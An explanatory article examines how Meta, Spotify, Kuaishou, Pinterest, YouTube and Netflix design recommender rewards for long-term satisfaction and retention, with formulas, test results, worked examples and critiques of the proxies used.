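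The team set the upper threshold so that 80% of videos above it would receive a positive answer, and the lower threshold so that 60% of videos below it would receive a negative one. About 40% of demoted videos would therefore have received a positive answer. The demotion starts at zero and grows as the prediction falls, which limits the harm from mistakes near the threshold. The fixed boost limits how far predicted return can lift a video, whereas Google multiplied predicted satisfaction by engagement.

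### The 14-day test

Bakhshi and colleagues tested the new ranking with live users for 14 days. The main results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |

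The conference version labels these figures as percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another. Sessions per user is a count, so only a percentage change makes sense for it. On that reading, the new ranking added about three sessions for every 10,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 5.6, so the effect on retention was tiny and barely distinguishable from zero.

Other platforms have reported gains of a similar size without asking users about returning. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou's satisfaction question raised its seven-day retention measure by 0.042% and 0.043% in two parts of the service. At TikTok, Yu and colleagues improved a model that predicts answers to questions such as whether the viewer liked a video, and long-term retention rose by 0.01%. These results suggest that an ordinary question about satisfaction can slightly improve retention, but they don't establish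 which question works best because the companies measured retention differently.

The published results include only statistically significant changes and no survey answers. Meta had a tested question about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, but the paper does not report whether the new ranking changed viewers' answers.

### A question selected for the platform's goal

Bakhshi and colleagues favoured the return question because it predicted whether users would come back, which the platform wants them to do. A question that doesn't predict return can still be a better guide to what is good for users. The person who fixed the tap got full value from the video and may have had no reason to open the app the next day. Another person might find it hard to stop watching and expect to be back tomorrow, but say that the videos were barely worth their time. The new formula would boost the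 videos that this second person expects to return for.

The correlation of 0.63 allows for many such cases, since one answer accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. The paper does not report how often people expected to return for videos they considered a poor use of time, which would indicate how much the choice of question matters.

The Meta researchers argue that the interests of users and the platform largely coincide. They note that reports, negative feedback and "not interested" responses fell while retention rose, and conclude that ranking by users' intentions can resolve old trade-offs between growth and responsibility. The evidence that users saw fewer unwanted videos is good, because the falls in reports and negative feedback are many times larger than their margins of error and users gave this feedback without being asked.

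But the prediction model uses negative feedback as an input, so some of the fall in negative feedback may come from demoting the kinds of video that people usually dismiss, regardless of what the survey adds. These measures also capture only objections to individual videos, so someone who meant to watch five videos and watched forty may have no single video to report.

The conference version makes narrower claims than the preprint, which presented the method as a way to pursue users' long-term interests. The researchers now acknowledge that next-day predictions and a 14-day test cannot establish longer-term value, though the title still includes "Long-Term User Value". In an ethics checklist, they state that they discuss the risk of optimising retention at the expense of wellbeing, but the discussion section does not address it.

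### How wording changes the answers

Cunningham and colleagues report that several other platforms also tried different wordings until they found survey questions whose answers correlated with their existing measures of quality. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Choosing questions this way can help a company find a useful one, but it can also make a controversial decision to demote certain posts look like a response to what users asked for.

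Small changes in wording can produce quite different results. Participants in the workshop behind that paper often saw significant differences between asking whether a post makes *you* angry and whether it would make *people* angry. They saw similar differences between asking whether someone likes a post and whether it is good for the world.

The answer options matter too. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything below four, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube once tried to spread out the answers by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". If nearly everyone gives a video a four or a five, the answers contain little information, which could help explain why the worth question did not improve Meta's predictions of whether users would return. Bakhshi and colleagues did not publish the distribution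 of answers, so this explanation is untested.

A platform can also ask separate questions for separate decisions. Yu and colleagues describe one TikTok survey about whether people liked a video and another about whether it was suitable for TikTok. People who consider a video unsuitable, or suitable only for adults, then choose a reason, such as sexual content, violence or spam. The company can learn from these answers why a video was unwelcome, which it can't learn from a low star rating. However, the researchers acknowledge that some people may answer at random.

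### Facebook's earlier tests

Facebook began using the worth question in ranking years before Meta compared it with the other two. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, May 2019) announced that Facebook would favour links it predicted people would find worthwhile. Facebook extended the change to photos and videos that August. The predictions combined patterns in the survey answers with the type of post, its source and the engagement it had received. In July 2020 Facebook began using surveys, along with hides and reports, to predict which posts people would not want to see.

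By 2021 Facebook was looking for more specific questions. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) describes plans to ask people which posts they found inspiring, which topics they wanted more or less of, and what they disliked about posts that attracted many angry reactions. Gupta argued that surveys give a fuller picture than engagement because people mostly answer them at a different time from when they react to a post.

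According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook ran a 15-day test in 2020 in which it also used predicted answers to the worth question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. That drop is more informative than a rise in favourable answers would have been, because Facebook measured something other than the answers it was predicting.

In a test described in a 2022 document, Facebook used light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X that hides a post, to improve a model that predicts whether someone will dislike a post. It then used surveys to judge the new ranking. Answers to the worth question improved by 3.3%, and answers about whether posts helped people understand political issues improved by 3.9%. The prevalence of inflammatory viral posts fell by 8% to 10%.

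The survey was a more independent check here than in Meta's test of the interest model, because Facebook had changed the ranking using one kind of feedback and evaluated it using another. The drawback is that negative feedback is scarce. Facebook found that people used positive reactions about 200 times as often as negative ones.

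## Spotify: rewarding podcast habits that last two months

Surveys ask people to judge an item soon after seeing it, whereas Spotify rewarded podcast recommendations that led someone to keep listening to a show for two months. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes the method, which Spotify uses in several parts of its app. The older system recommended the show a user was most likely to try, but the researchers found that users often didn't stick with those shows.

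### Why two months is a difficult target

One recommendation is such a small part of two months of listening that its effect is lost in the noise, even if Spotify recommends different shows at random to similar people and compares their total listening 60 days later. Maystre and colleagues compare the problem to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. In one of their experiments, two groups received recommendations with clearly different long-term results, but the researchers could not distinguish the groups by their total podcast listening over 60 days, even with a sample of 2.56 million.

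Credit is also hard to assign. Suppose someone finds a history podcast through search, the home page suggests it again a week later, and two months later they are listening to every episode. The search result and the reminder both helped, and an earlier playlist may have helped too by getting them interested in history. The search result may have been valuable only because the reminder followed it.

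The way teams are organised is another obstacle. Separate teams run the home page, search and playlists, and each tries to improve its own immediate results. Optimising for habits that last two months seems to require all of them to work together.

### A record for each listener and show

The researchers hypothesize that recommendations help people in the long run by starting habits with particular shows. Spotify therefore predicts only how a recommendation will change a person's future listening to the recommended show, not their total listening.

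To do this, the system needs a record of each person's relationship with each show. The researchers' version holds several running averages, which the system updates every day:

new value = α × old value + (1 − α) × (1 if the person listened today, otherwise 0)

The higher α is, the more slowly the average changes. Suppose α is 0.95 for one average and 0.5 for another. Someone who listened daily for a month and then stopped for a week would have values of about 0.55 and 0.01. Someone who tried the show for the first time yesterday would have 0.05 and 0.50. The two averages together can distinguish a lapsed regular listener from a newcomer.

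The reward is 1 for every day on which the person listens to a show, however long they listen. The value of recommending a show is then:

[P(listen if recommended) − P(listen if not)] × [1 + R(after listening) − R(after not listening)]

Here P is the probability that the person listens today, and R is the expected number of later days on which they return to the show. Both brackets subtract what would have happened anyway, so a recommendation gets credit only for the additional listening.

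In an invented example, someone hears the same news podcast nearly every morning. They have a 90% chance of listening today with a recommendation and 88% without one, and missing today would lower their expected return days only from 50 to 49.5. Counting today's listen as one day, the recommendation is worth 0.02 × (1 + 0.5), or 0.03. The same person has a 20% chance of listening to a show they used to like if the app recommends it and 5% otherwise. Listening today would raise their expected return days for that show from 3 to 8, so this recommendation is worth 0.15 × (1 + 5), or 0.90. Maystre and colleagues studied recommendations of shows people used to like only in old data, for three shows, and ran their live tests on shows that were new to the listener.

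### Scoring a show that nobody has tried yet

For a new show the formula becomes much simpler, because people rarely stumble on one particular podcast among so many. Spotify checked this by choosing recommendations for a comparison group and not displaying them. People in that group were about ten times less likely to discover the chosen show. The researchers could therefore ignore what would have happened without the recommendation:

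score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

In an invented example, a celebrity interview show has a 10% chance of a first listen, and people who try it return on one later day on average. A history series has a 4% chance, and people who try it return on 11 later days on average. The older system would recommend the interview show. Under the new score, which multiplies the chance of a first listen by the average number of listening days, counting the first day, the interview show gets 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 and the history series gets 0.04 × 12 = 0.48.

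Spotify already had a model of the first number, trained on recent responses to recommendations in the same part of the app. The second number, which the researchers call stickiness, comes from a new model. For each show, they collected people who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier and counted the days on which each person returned to it. They then fitted a linear regression to predict that count from a list of numbers describing the person's tastes, so the same show can be stickier for one listener than for another.

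The stickiness model can learn from discoveries made anywhere in the app, including through search, and over a long period. In the researchers' first live test, the typical show had about 7,000 such discoveries. Pooling them and counting only listening to the recommended show makes the estimates far more precise. The standard error of the comparison based on total listening was more than 350 times as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as much data, so that comparison would need more than 120,000 times as much data (about 350²) to match the new method's precision.

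The split also suits how Spotify is organised. A central team maintains the stickiness model, and the team behind each page multiplies that model's output by its own prediction of a first listen.

### One step of policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, an action's Q-value is the expected total reward from taking that action now and then following the existing policy. The score above estimates a Q-value, leaving out a part that is the same for every candidate show. It estimates how many listening days will follow if Spotify changes only this recommendation and everything else in the app stays the same.

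A standard theorem shows that always picking the action with the highest Q-value gives a policy at least as good as the old one in every state. This is one step of policy improvement. A full optimisation would collect new data under the improved policy, re-estimate the Q-values and repeat until the choices stopped changing. Spotify took a single step, for one part of the app at a time, so its stickiness estimates depend on how the rest of the app behaved when Spotify collected the data. If people returned to a show partly because the home page reminded them of it, and another team later removed the reminders, the estimates would be too high.

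The theorem requires correct Q-values, and the simple formula gives these only under some strong assumptions:

- Recommending one show has no effect on future listening to any other show.
- Once the system knows a person's updated relationship with a show, it makes no difference whether a recommendation or a search led to the latest listen.
- A person's tastes, current context and relationship with the show contain everything in their history that matters for the prediction.

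Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is probably false. A new favourite can displace an old one or lead someone to explore related shows, and a bad suggestion can make them close the app. The 120,000-fold saving also depends on the first assumption, because the precise method and the noisy one estimate the same quantity only if other listening stays unchanged. The second assumption held up well in a live test, where people who found shows through a recommendation returned almost exactly as often as the model had predicted from discoveries across the app.

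### The banner test and the 81% figure

That test used a banner near the top of Spotify's home page in 12 markets. For each market, editors had picked 3 to 74 podcasts that were original and exclusive to Spotify. During one week, each user received one recommendation from this list, and the researchers tracked their listening to the recommended show for 60 days. They randomly assigned users to the old method, the new method or one of two simpler versions that used a show's average stickiness for everyone.

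For about 37% of users, all four methods picked the same show, partly because some lists were short. The results cover the other 63%, for whom the new method produced fewer first listens than the old one, but 32% more days of listening to the recommended show and 81% more minutes. Median listening also rose by more than 80%, so a few very heavy listeners can't account for the increase.

The 81% rise applies only to minutes spent on the one recommended show. Suppose that under the old method, people averaged 2 minutes on that show over 60 days and 600 minutes on podcasts in total. An 81% rise would add 1.6 minutes, or about 0.3% of their podcast listening, and less if the new show replaced another. The figure also excludes users for whom both methods picked the same show. If they listened to that show as much as the others listened to theirs under the old method, the rise across all users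 would be about 51%.

A longer experiment measured podcast listening across the whole app. For nine weeks, a row near the top of Spotify's home page showed podcasts new to the user, ranked by either the old method or the new one. Tens of thousands of shows were eligible.

| Measure | Change with the new method |
|---|---|
| Total podcast minutes in week 8 | +1.7% |
| Minutes spent on newly discovered podcasts in the first six weeks | +6.2% |
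| Users with at least one lasting discovery in the first six weeks | +5.4% |

A lasting discovery was a new show that someone listened to on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. For a person who listens to five hours of podcasts a week, a 1.7% rise is about five more minutes a week. That is a large effect for a change to one row of one page. It also shows that the new habits did not merely replace other podcasts, though they could have replaced music, which none of the three measures covers. The gain in weekly listening took many weeks to build, so a launch test of one or two weeks would have underestimated it.

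### Learning before the 60 days are over

The stickiness model can learn from a listener only after 60 days, so it has no data on a podcast released last month. Spotify gave such shows a fixed default. This is a serious weakness because stickiness differs widely even between shows in the same category, as McDonald and colleagues (2023) found in the first paper on *Impatient Bandits*.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of that work, uses the results that arrive before the final reward is known. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the outcome of each choice. Most bandits either wait for the final reward or replace it with something quicker to measure, such as whether the listener came back the next day. A next-day return would be a poor measure for a weekly podcast, which may not have a new episode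 by then.

The new method starts from the history of older shows. For each show, let θ be a list of 60 numbers, the average listening on each day after discovery. The model assumes:

θ ~ N(μ, Σ) and Y ~ N(θ, V)

N is the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The list μ is the average pattern among past shows, and Σ describes how the days vary together, for example whether shows with many listeners on day 8 also tend to have many on day 50. Y is one person's listening record, and V describes how people differ from the show's average. As each day's data arrive, Bayes' rule updates the estimate for all 60 days, including those still to come.

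Suppose past shows averaged 6 days of listening over two months, but shows whose listeners were active on four of the first ten days averaged 15. If a new show's listeners are also active on four of the first ten days, the model's estimate rises from 6 towards 15, most of the way if thousands of people have tried the show and only a little if ten have.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to 200 Spotify podcasts and tested it on 200 later ones. Its predictions were fairly accurate after 10 days. In simulations based on these data, a bandit using the model did almost as well as one that could see all 60 days at once. One that used only next-day returns kept making poor choices, and one that waited for the full 60 days did no better until the first complete results arrived. When the researchers replaced the averages and variances fitted to past shows with uninformative ones, the model's advantage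 over waiting disappeared.

They also proved an upper limit on the expected loss from recommending shows other than the best one. In the simplest case, early results multiply this limit by e^(−I), where I is the information they add about a show's true average. If I is 1, the limit falls to 37% of its value without early results.

Spotify then compared the method with the 60-day stickiness model in a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. Both groups saw a row of podcasts they had never tried, and only the stickiness estimates differed. For recently released shows, each recommendation that appeared on screen led to nearly 30% more discoveries and over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days. For the whole row, days of listening per recommendation rose by 7% and minutes by more than 10%, while discoveries fell slightly. Spotify later extended the method to all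 users.

In the simulations, the bandit sometimes recommended shows with uncertain estimates to gather more data. Spotify's live test ranked shows only by their current estimates, so a new show that few people had tried could stay low in the ranking for lack of evidence. The test also moved recommendations away from the less sticky half of recent shows, which helps listeners only if stickiness is a good measure of what they want.

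### Newer systems with shorter goals

Spotify hasn't adopted the two-month goal everywhere. A system it deployed in March 2025 adjusts the mix of music, podcasts and other content to the listener's situation. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) explains that the system's reward is short-term engagement and leaves long-term satisfaction to future work.

*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes GLIDE, another recent system, which looks for podcasts outside a person's existing habits. A show counts as habitual if the person listened to it for at least 10 minutes in the past 28 days. GLIDE is a small language model that reads a code for each episode the person recently played and generates codes for episodes they might like next. In a 21-day test, adding its suggestions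 to the existing candidates raised streams per user by 5.4% for non-habitual shows and by 14.3% for entirely new ones. Overall engagement and user satisfaction did not fall.

These streams are similar to the first listens that the older podcast system maximised. Three weeks is too short to tell how many became habits, and D'Amico and colleagues list better evaluation of long-term recommendations as future work.

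### What a lasting habit reveals about its listener

Returning to a show is better evidence of its value than clicking on it, because a misleading title can lead someone to listen once. Someone who comes back on 11 days knows what the show is like and has had many chances to stop, so the title is unlikely to be why they keep listening.

Maystre and colleagues describe their goal as long-term satisfaction, but they measured only listening. Their reward is engagement with a show, added up over 60 days. It isn't even retention, because their mathematical model assumes that recommendations have no effect on whether people leave Spotify. (Other services do reward return visits to the service itself.)

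Counting days also favours daily shows over short series. Someone who spends a weekend finishing a six-part series about managing debt, and changes how they handle money, adds at most two days. Someone who half-listens to a daily gossip show while washing up can add 60. The reward is the same for a habit the person wanted and one they would like to break, so the system can gain by creating either.

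Many people also want to listen to things that they don't get round to playing. *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022) compares podcast recommenders trained on subscriptions with ones trained on plays, in a live test on a platform with millions of users. The two kinds led to substantially different listening. Training on plays could favour certain types of podcast and undermine users' aspirations, and deliberately balancing the recommendations helped to correct this. The test did not include a two-month reward, which might do better than single plays if people stick with the shows they aspire to hear. But a habit-based score still depends only on listening, so a language course that someone subscribes to but never starts adds nothing to it.

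After two months, the randomly assigned groups in Spotify's experiments had different listening habits. Spotify could have surveyed both groups about whether the shows they had taken up were worth the time and whether they wanted to keep listening.

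## Return visits as the reward at Kuaishou, YouTube, Netflix and Pinterest

Spotify rewarded its recommender when people returned to a particular show. A platform can also reward returns to the service itself, which are closer to what its executives want but harder to trace to any one recommendation. Kuaishou has trained a recommender directly on the time until people come back. Netflix, Pinterest and YouTube mostly reward actions that happen sooner, such as finishing a series or saving a picture, and expect them to lead to more visits or greater satisfaction later.

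### Kuaishou: minimising the time until the next visit

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a method called RLUR that Kuaishou uses in its short-video app. A session starts when someone opens the app and ends when they leave. The policy learns to minimise:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Here T₁ is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after that, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

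Whenever the app requests more videos, the policy sets eight weights, each between 0 and 4, for existing predictions such as whether the user will like a video, comment on it or watch it for a long time. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. This is the usual weighted ranking formula, except that the weights change with the user's state.

The length of a gap is known only when the user returns, and they may have made dozens of requests before leaving. With a discount of 0.95 per request, a gap that began 50 requests later would count for only 8% of its length. RLUR therefore applies the discount only between sessions, so the gap counts in full for every request in the session before it.

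That still doesn't show which request helped to bring the person back. RLUR therefore also trains the policy to maximise engagement, with quicker rewards for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares, and gives it a bonus for exploring unfamiliar user histories. One network estimates the future gaps and another estimates the quicker rewards, and the policy learns from both.

People also come back for reasons unrelated to the videos, such as a free evening or a big news event. To reduce this noise, Cai and colleagues divide each gap between visits by a rough estimate of its expected length. A model predicts the probability that the user will stay away longer than some threshold, and multiplying that probability by the threshold gives a lower bound on the average gap. With a threshold of 20 hours, a user with a 20% chance of staying away longer has an estimate of 4 hours, and one with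 an 80% chance has an estimate of 16. If both return after 8 hours, their scores are 2 and 0.5. Lower is better, so only the less regular user's return counts in favour of the recommendations. The team caps the score at 3 to stop long absences, such as a two-week holiday, from dominating the data. It also trains separate policies for highly active and less active users, because the active group's habits would otherwise dominate the learning.

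In a simulation built from public Kuaishou data, users returned after an average of 2.04 days when a standard automatic search chose the ranking weights, and after 1.89 days with RLUR. Kuaishou then compared the two methods on live users for more than 100 days.

| Measure | Change with RLUR |
|---|---|
| App opens | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Retention the next day | +0.053% |
| Retention after seven days | +0.063% |

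Someone who opened the app ten times a week would open it one extra time about every 22 weeks. Cai and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but they state that a change of 0.01% in retention or 0.1% in daily users is statistically significant on short-video platforms. No live group used RLUR without the rewards for watch time and interactions, so it's unclear from the test how much of the gain came from rewarding returns.

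App opens rose more than twice as much as daily users did. If Kuaishou averaged app opens over everyone in each group, more than half of the increase came from people opening the app more often on days when they were already using it.

The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100, for reasons the team does not explain. A two-week launch test would have missed most of the gains. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to distrust early results more generally. A new algorithm changes who stays on a service, and experiments give a biased picture of long-term performance until the mix of users settles. For example, a recommender that persuades more casual users to stay could lower average watch time even if no individual watches less.

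### PrefRec: learning a reward from whole histories

RLUR needs elaborate adjustments because people return after a whole session, while the policy needs a reward for every step. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, try to learn those step-by-step rewards from comparisons between longer histories. A judge looks at two histories of 100 requests each and chooses the better one. A reward model then gives every step a number, adds up the numbers for each history, and predicts the judge's choice:

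P(judge prefers A) = e^(total for A) / (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the model predicts that the judge will prefer A 73% of the time. Training raises the rewards of steps typical of preferred histories, and a policy then learns to maximise those rewards, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the paper's experiments, a short program judged the user histories, although the full title refers to "human preferences". To score visit frequency, the program divided each user's average gap between visits by the gap after a given session, rounded down, and capped the result at 5. Someone who usually returned after 24 hours but came back after 8 would get a 3 for that session. The program preferred whichever history had the higher total. The reward model therefore learned from a rule under which more frequent visits are always better.

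The team used 20,000 pairs of histories from a short-video platform. On other users' histories, PrefRec scored 1.77 for visit frequency, against 1.14 for the best of seven alternatives. Those scores come from the same formula that the program used to judge the pairs, and no live users received the recommendations. The method could still be useful with human judges. A platform could show people summaries of two of their past months and ask which they would rather repeat, and some might choose the month with fewer visits.

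### Behaviours that predict visits five months later

Another way around the delay is to reward a surrogate, an early behaviour that predicts the later outcome. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, searched for surrogates on an unnamed platform with billions of users. Of two million people who visited rarely, only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later, which leaves few successes to learn from. The team examined five families of behaviour:

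- **Variety:** how many topics a person's consumption covers and how evenly it is spread among them.
- **Repetition:** the share of items that the person had consumed before.
- **Depth:** the share of items that the person mostly finished or spent a long time on.
- **Persistence:** the share of topics that the person came back to several times.
- **Page revisits:** the time between visits to the home page, the search page or the pages where people consume items.

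The researchers divided 20 weeks into ten two-week periods and selected people who visited rarely in the second. They used a model made of many decision trees to predict which of these people would be frequent visitors at the end, based on their behaviour in the second period and how it had changed since the first. The model's AUC was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Among people who had consumed similar numbers of items at the start, the AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.63, so part of the original accuracy had come from distinguishing heavier users from lighter ones.

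Two measures were the most consistently useful across these groups: variety and the time between home-page visits. The researchers measured variety as entropy:

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's consumption in topic i. Someone who divides their time equally between two topics has an entropy of 0.69, and someone who divides it equally among five has 1.61.

The researchers added each surrogate to the reward of a REINFORCE recommender in a separate live test. For variety, they multiplied the original reward by e^(5 × change in D), so an item that raised a person's entropy by 0.02 received about 10% more reward. Visits to the platform and its overall measure of enjoyment both increased, and the difference from the control group grew during the test. For home-page visits, an item received 11 times its usual reward if the person soon came back to the home page and consumed something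 at length. Visits to the platform also increased in this test, mainly among people who had visited rarely.

Rewarding quick returns to the home page and rewarding variety both led to more return visits. The result for variety is more informative, because a quick return to the home page is already a kind of return visit, while variety is a different behaviour.

Wang and colleagues argue that a behaviour that predicts well in many resampled groups of users is more likely to be a cause of later visits. But resampling can't remove a hidden cause that operates in every group, such as having more free time, so the live tests are much better evidence.

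### The test a surrogate must pass

The idea of a surrogate comes from medicine, where a trial might measure blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks would take years. Predicting the outcome is not enough. The treatment should affect the outcome only through the surrogate. For a recommender, this means that once we know whether a user showed the behaviour, knowing which recommender they had should tell us nothing more about their chance of returning:

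P(return | behaviour, recommender) = P(return | behaviour)

A behaviour that is more common among loyal users but doesn't make anyone return fails this test. In an invented example, a service has 200 loyal users and 800 casual users, and 90% of the loyal users and 20% of the casual users return the next month. Loyal users save more items, but saving has no effect on whether anyone returns. If a new recommender persuades many more casual users to save something, the extra saves don't bring more of them back.

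| | Loyal users who save | Casual users who save | Savers who return | All users who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recommender | 100 | 40 | 98 of 140 (70%) | 340 |
| New recommender | 100 | 240 | 138 of 340 (41%) | 340 |

Under the old recommender, 70% of savers returned but only 28% of other users did. The new recommender produces more savers, but the number of returning users stays at 340 because the new savers are still casual users. An analyst who assumed the old rates would continue would have predicted about 424.

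Return visits could even fall if the new recommender gets its additional saves by filling the feed with striking pictures that annoy people looking for something specific. The recommender would then affect return visits in a way that saves do not measure.

### Pinterest: which early behaviours to trust

People use Pinterest to find and save images and links, called Pins. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) screened about a thousand candidate measures of behaviour on Pinterest. They took users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks and looked for behaviour on a given day that predicted at least three active days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% of these users became that active.

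Nearly every count goes up on a day when someone browses more, so the team calculated actions per Pin seen and compared that rate with the user's recent median. For example, someone who normally sees 100 Pins a day and clicks 5 might see 400 one day and click 12. Clicks have more than doubled, but the rate has fallen from 5% to 3%.

This adjustment reversed several findings. Clicks and light browsing across many categories had seemed to predict more frequent use, but after the adjustment they predicted less frequent use. Saves and long explorations from one Pin to related ones still predicted more frequent use. The adjustment removes the effect of a busy day, but the team acknowledges that these are still correlations.

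Pinterest made three changes to its home feed based on the findings. The ranking model now credits a Pin for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session. It also penalises Pins that people open and abandon almost immediately. Its training gives double weight to Pins that a user engaged with outside the user's established interests.

Pinterest first applied the penalty to any Pin abandoned within one second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging and returning less. For these users, a look of only half a second was already much more likely to lead to a save or another useful action, so the penalty had treated some promising visits as failures. Pinterest reduced their limit to half a second and adjusted the weight of the penalty. In a month-long test of the new version, the number of active users rose in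 both groups.

A separate Pinterest model rewards returns to saved Pins. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) added an output to the related-Pins ranking model to predict whether a user will save a Pin and revisit it. A revisit counts if the user sees the Pin again in their own collection on the same day or taps on it there within about a week. Users tap on roughly 9% of saved Pins in that time. The ranking formula gives the new prediction 1.27 times the weight of a predicted save.

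Pinterest tested the model for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Saves | +0.94% |
| Taps on saved Pins within a week | +1.18% |
| Total time spent | +0.39% |
| Active users | +0.10% |

Before the test, Jiang and colleagues had found that people who revisited a Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month. They warn that this may be because active people tend to come back sooner anyway. Random assignment shows that the new ranking increased the number of active users, but not that revisits were the reason. Saves and time spent also rose, and either could reflect some other improvement in the recommendations.

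The model increased saves most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and reduced them for finance, health and quotations. People often save Pins about health, parenting and do-it-yourself projects but revisit them less, and Jiang and colleagues note that these topics involve more practice in real life. Someone who saves an exercise for back pain and then does it every morning from memory produces no revisit, so the model learns to score the Pin lower than a picture they look at again.

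### YouTube: what a click adds

A loyal viewer will watch a great deal in the coming weeks whatever YouTube recommends now, so a system that credits each click with all later viewing will mistake loyalty for success. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, subtract the value that YouTube would expect if the viewer left the list without clicking:

lift = expected value after clicking − expected value after leaving

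Earlier methods generally assumed that the value after leaving was zero, even though people who leave a list often come back later through the home page or search. Suppose a loyal viewer's expected value is 103 after a click and 100 after leaving, while an occasional viewer's is 9 and 4. Subtracting the value after leaving shows that the click adds 3 for the loyal viewer and 5 for the occasional one. Spotify's formula for podcasts uses a similar subtraction.

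These formulas measure value as viewers' satisfaction with what they watch, summed over time, with later satisfaction discounted. A return visit therefore adds nothing unless the viewer watches something they find satisfying.

The system then ranks each video by:

score = P(click) / [P(click) + P(leave)] × lift

Both probabilities apply when the viewer looks at that video in the list. In an invented example, one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the viewer leave, and a lift of 6, for a score of 3.0. Another has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of making the viewer leave, and a lift of 5, for a score of about 4.2. The second video ranks higher because viewers who don't click it will usually keep looking. Wu and colleagues prove that ranking by this score is best if viewers go down the list one video at a time and their future value depends only on what they click.

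YouTube trains the model on about 1% of traffic, which the model itself ranks. This avoids much of the distortion that comes from training on an older policy's logs.

In live tests, a simpler version of the system raised YouTube's own measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%) compared with a hand-designed formula. Adding the probability of leaving raised it by a further 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%). These results don't measure how often people return.

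### Netflix: when the proxy rises and the result falls

Netflix wants members to keep renewing their subscriptions, but Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, consider renewals alone impractical as the reward. They calculate a proxy reward from what a member does with a recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. Because a member may take weeks to finish a series, another model predicts the missing feedback so that the recommender can learn before it arrives.

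A model can earn a higher proxy reward and still make members less satisfied. Pan and colleagues report that models that looked better on past data often produced flat or even negative results in live tests. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) had described the same problem at Netflix, where large gains on past data sometimes disappeared with live users and, in rare cases, turned into losses.

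They explain that the link between a proxy and satisfaction can hold for familiar recommendations but fail when a model goes beyond them. Suppose members who finish more titles tend to keep their subscriptions. A simple model might raise completion by matching people with better programmes. A more powerful one could learn that nearly everyone finishes short comedy specials and recommend too many of them to members who subscribe for long dramas. As Steck and colleagues point out, a more powerful model trained on the wrong objective will optimise that objective more accurately.

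Netflix responds by revising the proxy reward and testing again until the live results improve. The live test is therefore the real check on the proxy, so its length and the measure it uses matter a lot.

In August 2026 Netflix described a newer system that also uses reward models. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, adapted a language model to read a description of a member's viewing history and score every title in the catalogue. Separate reward models estimate the long-term value of each past engagement. They give more credit to viewing that tends to bring members back, lead them to explore more of the catalogue or keep them watching over time. Other rewards serve business goals, such as the balance between films, games and live events. Netflix combines them into one weight for each training example:

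loss = Σ (weightᵢ × prediction errorᵢ)

If a play that led to weeks of further viewing has a weight of 2 and a play that led to none has a weight of 0.5, the same error adds four times as much to the training loss on the first play, so the model learns to predict valuable choices more accurately. Unlike a policy trained by full reinforcement learning, it doesn't generate new recommendations during training and learn from their scores. Netflix's early experiments with reinforcement learning produced further gains, but training was expensive, and the team preferred weighted examples because they are easier to deploy and maintain.

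GenRec ran on about 10% of Netflix's traffic for four weeks and produced a statistically significant 0.006% increase in the company's core metric. If that metric counted members who stayed, the increase would be six more members for every 100,000. The control group used Netflix's existing ranker, which differs from GenRec in design, inputs and training data, so the test doesn't show whether the reward weights contributed to the gain. Four weeks also covers only about one monthly renewal.

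### Does coming back show that people value a service?

Steck and colleagues argue that Netflix can measure the value of its recommender by how much it increases retention, because members pay every month and their satisfaction is closely tied to whether they stay. A misleading picture is unlikely to keep someone paying for a year when they could spend the money elsewhere. Members can also apply their own standards by leaving when they dislike the selection, so the company doesn't have to decide whether a documentary is worth more than a cartoon.

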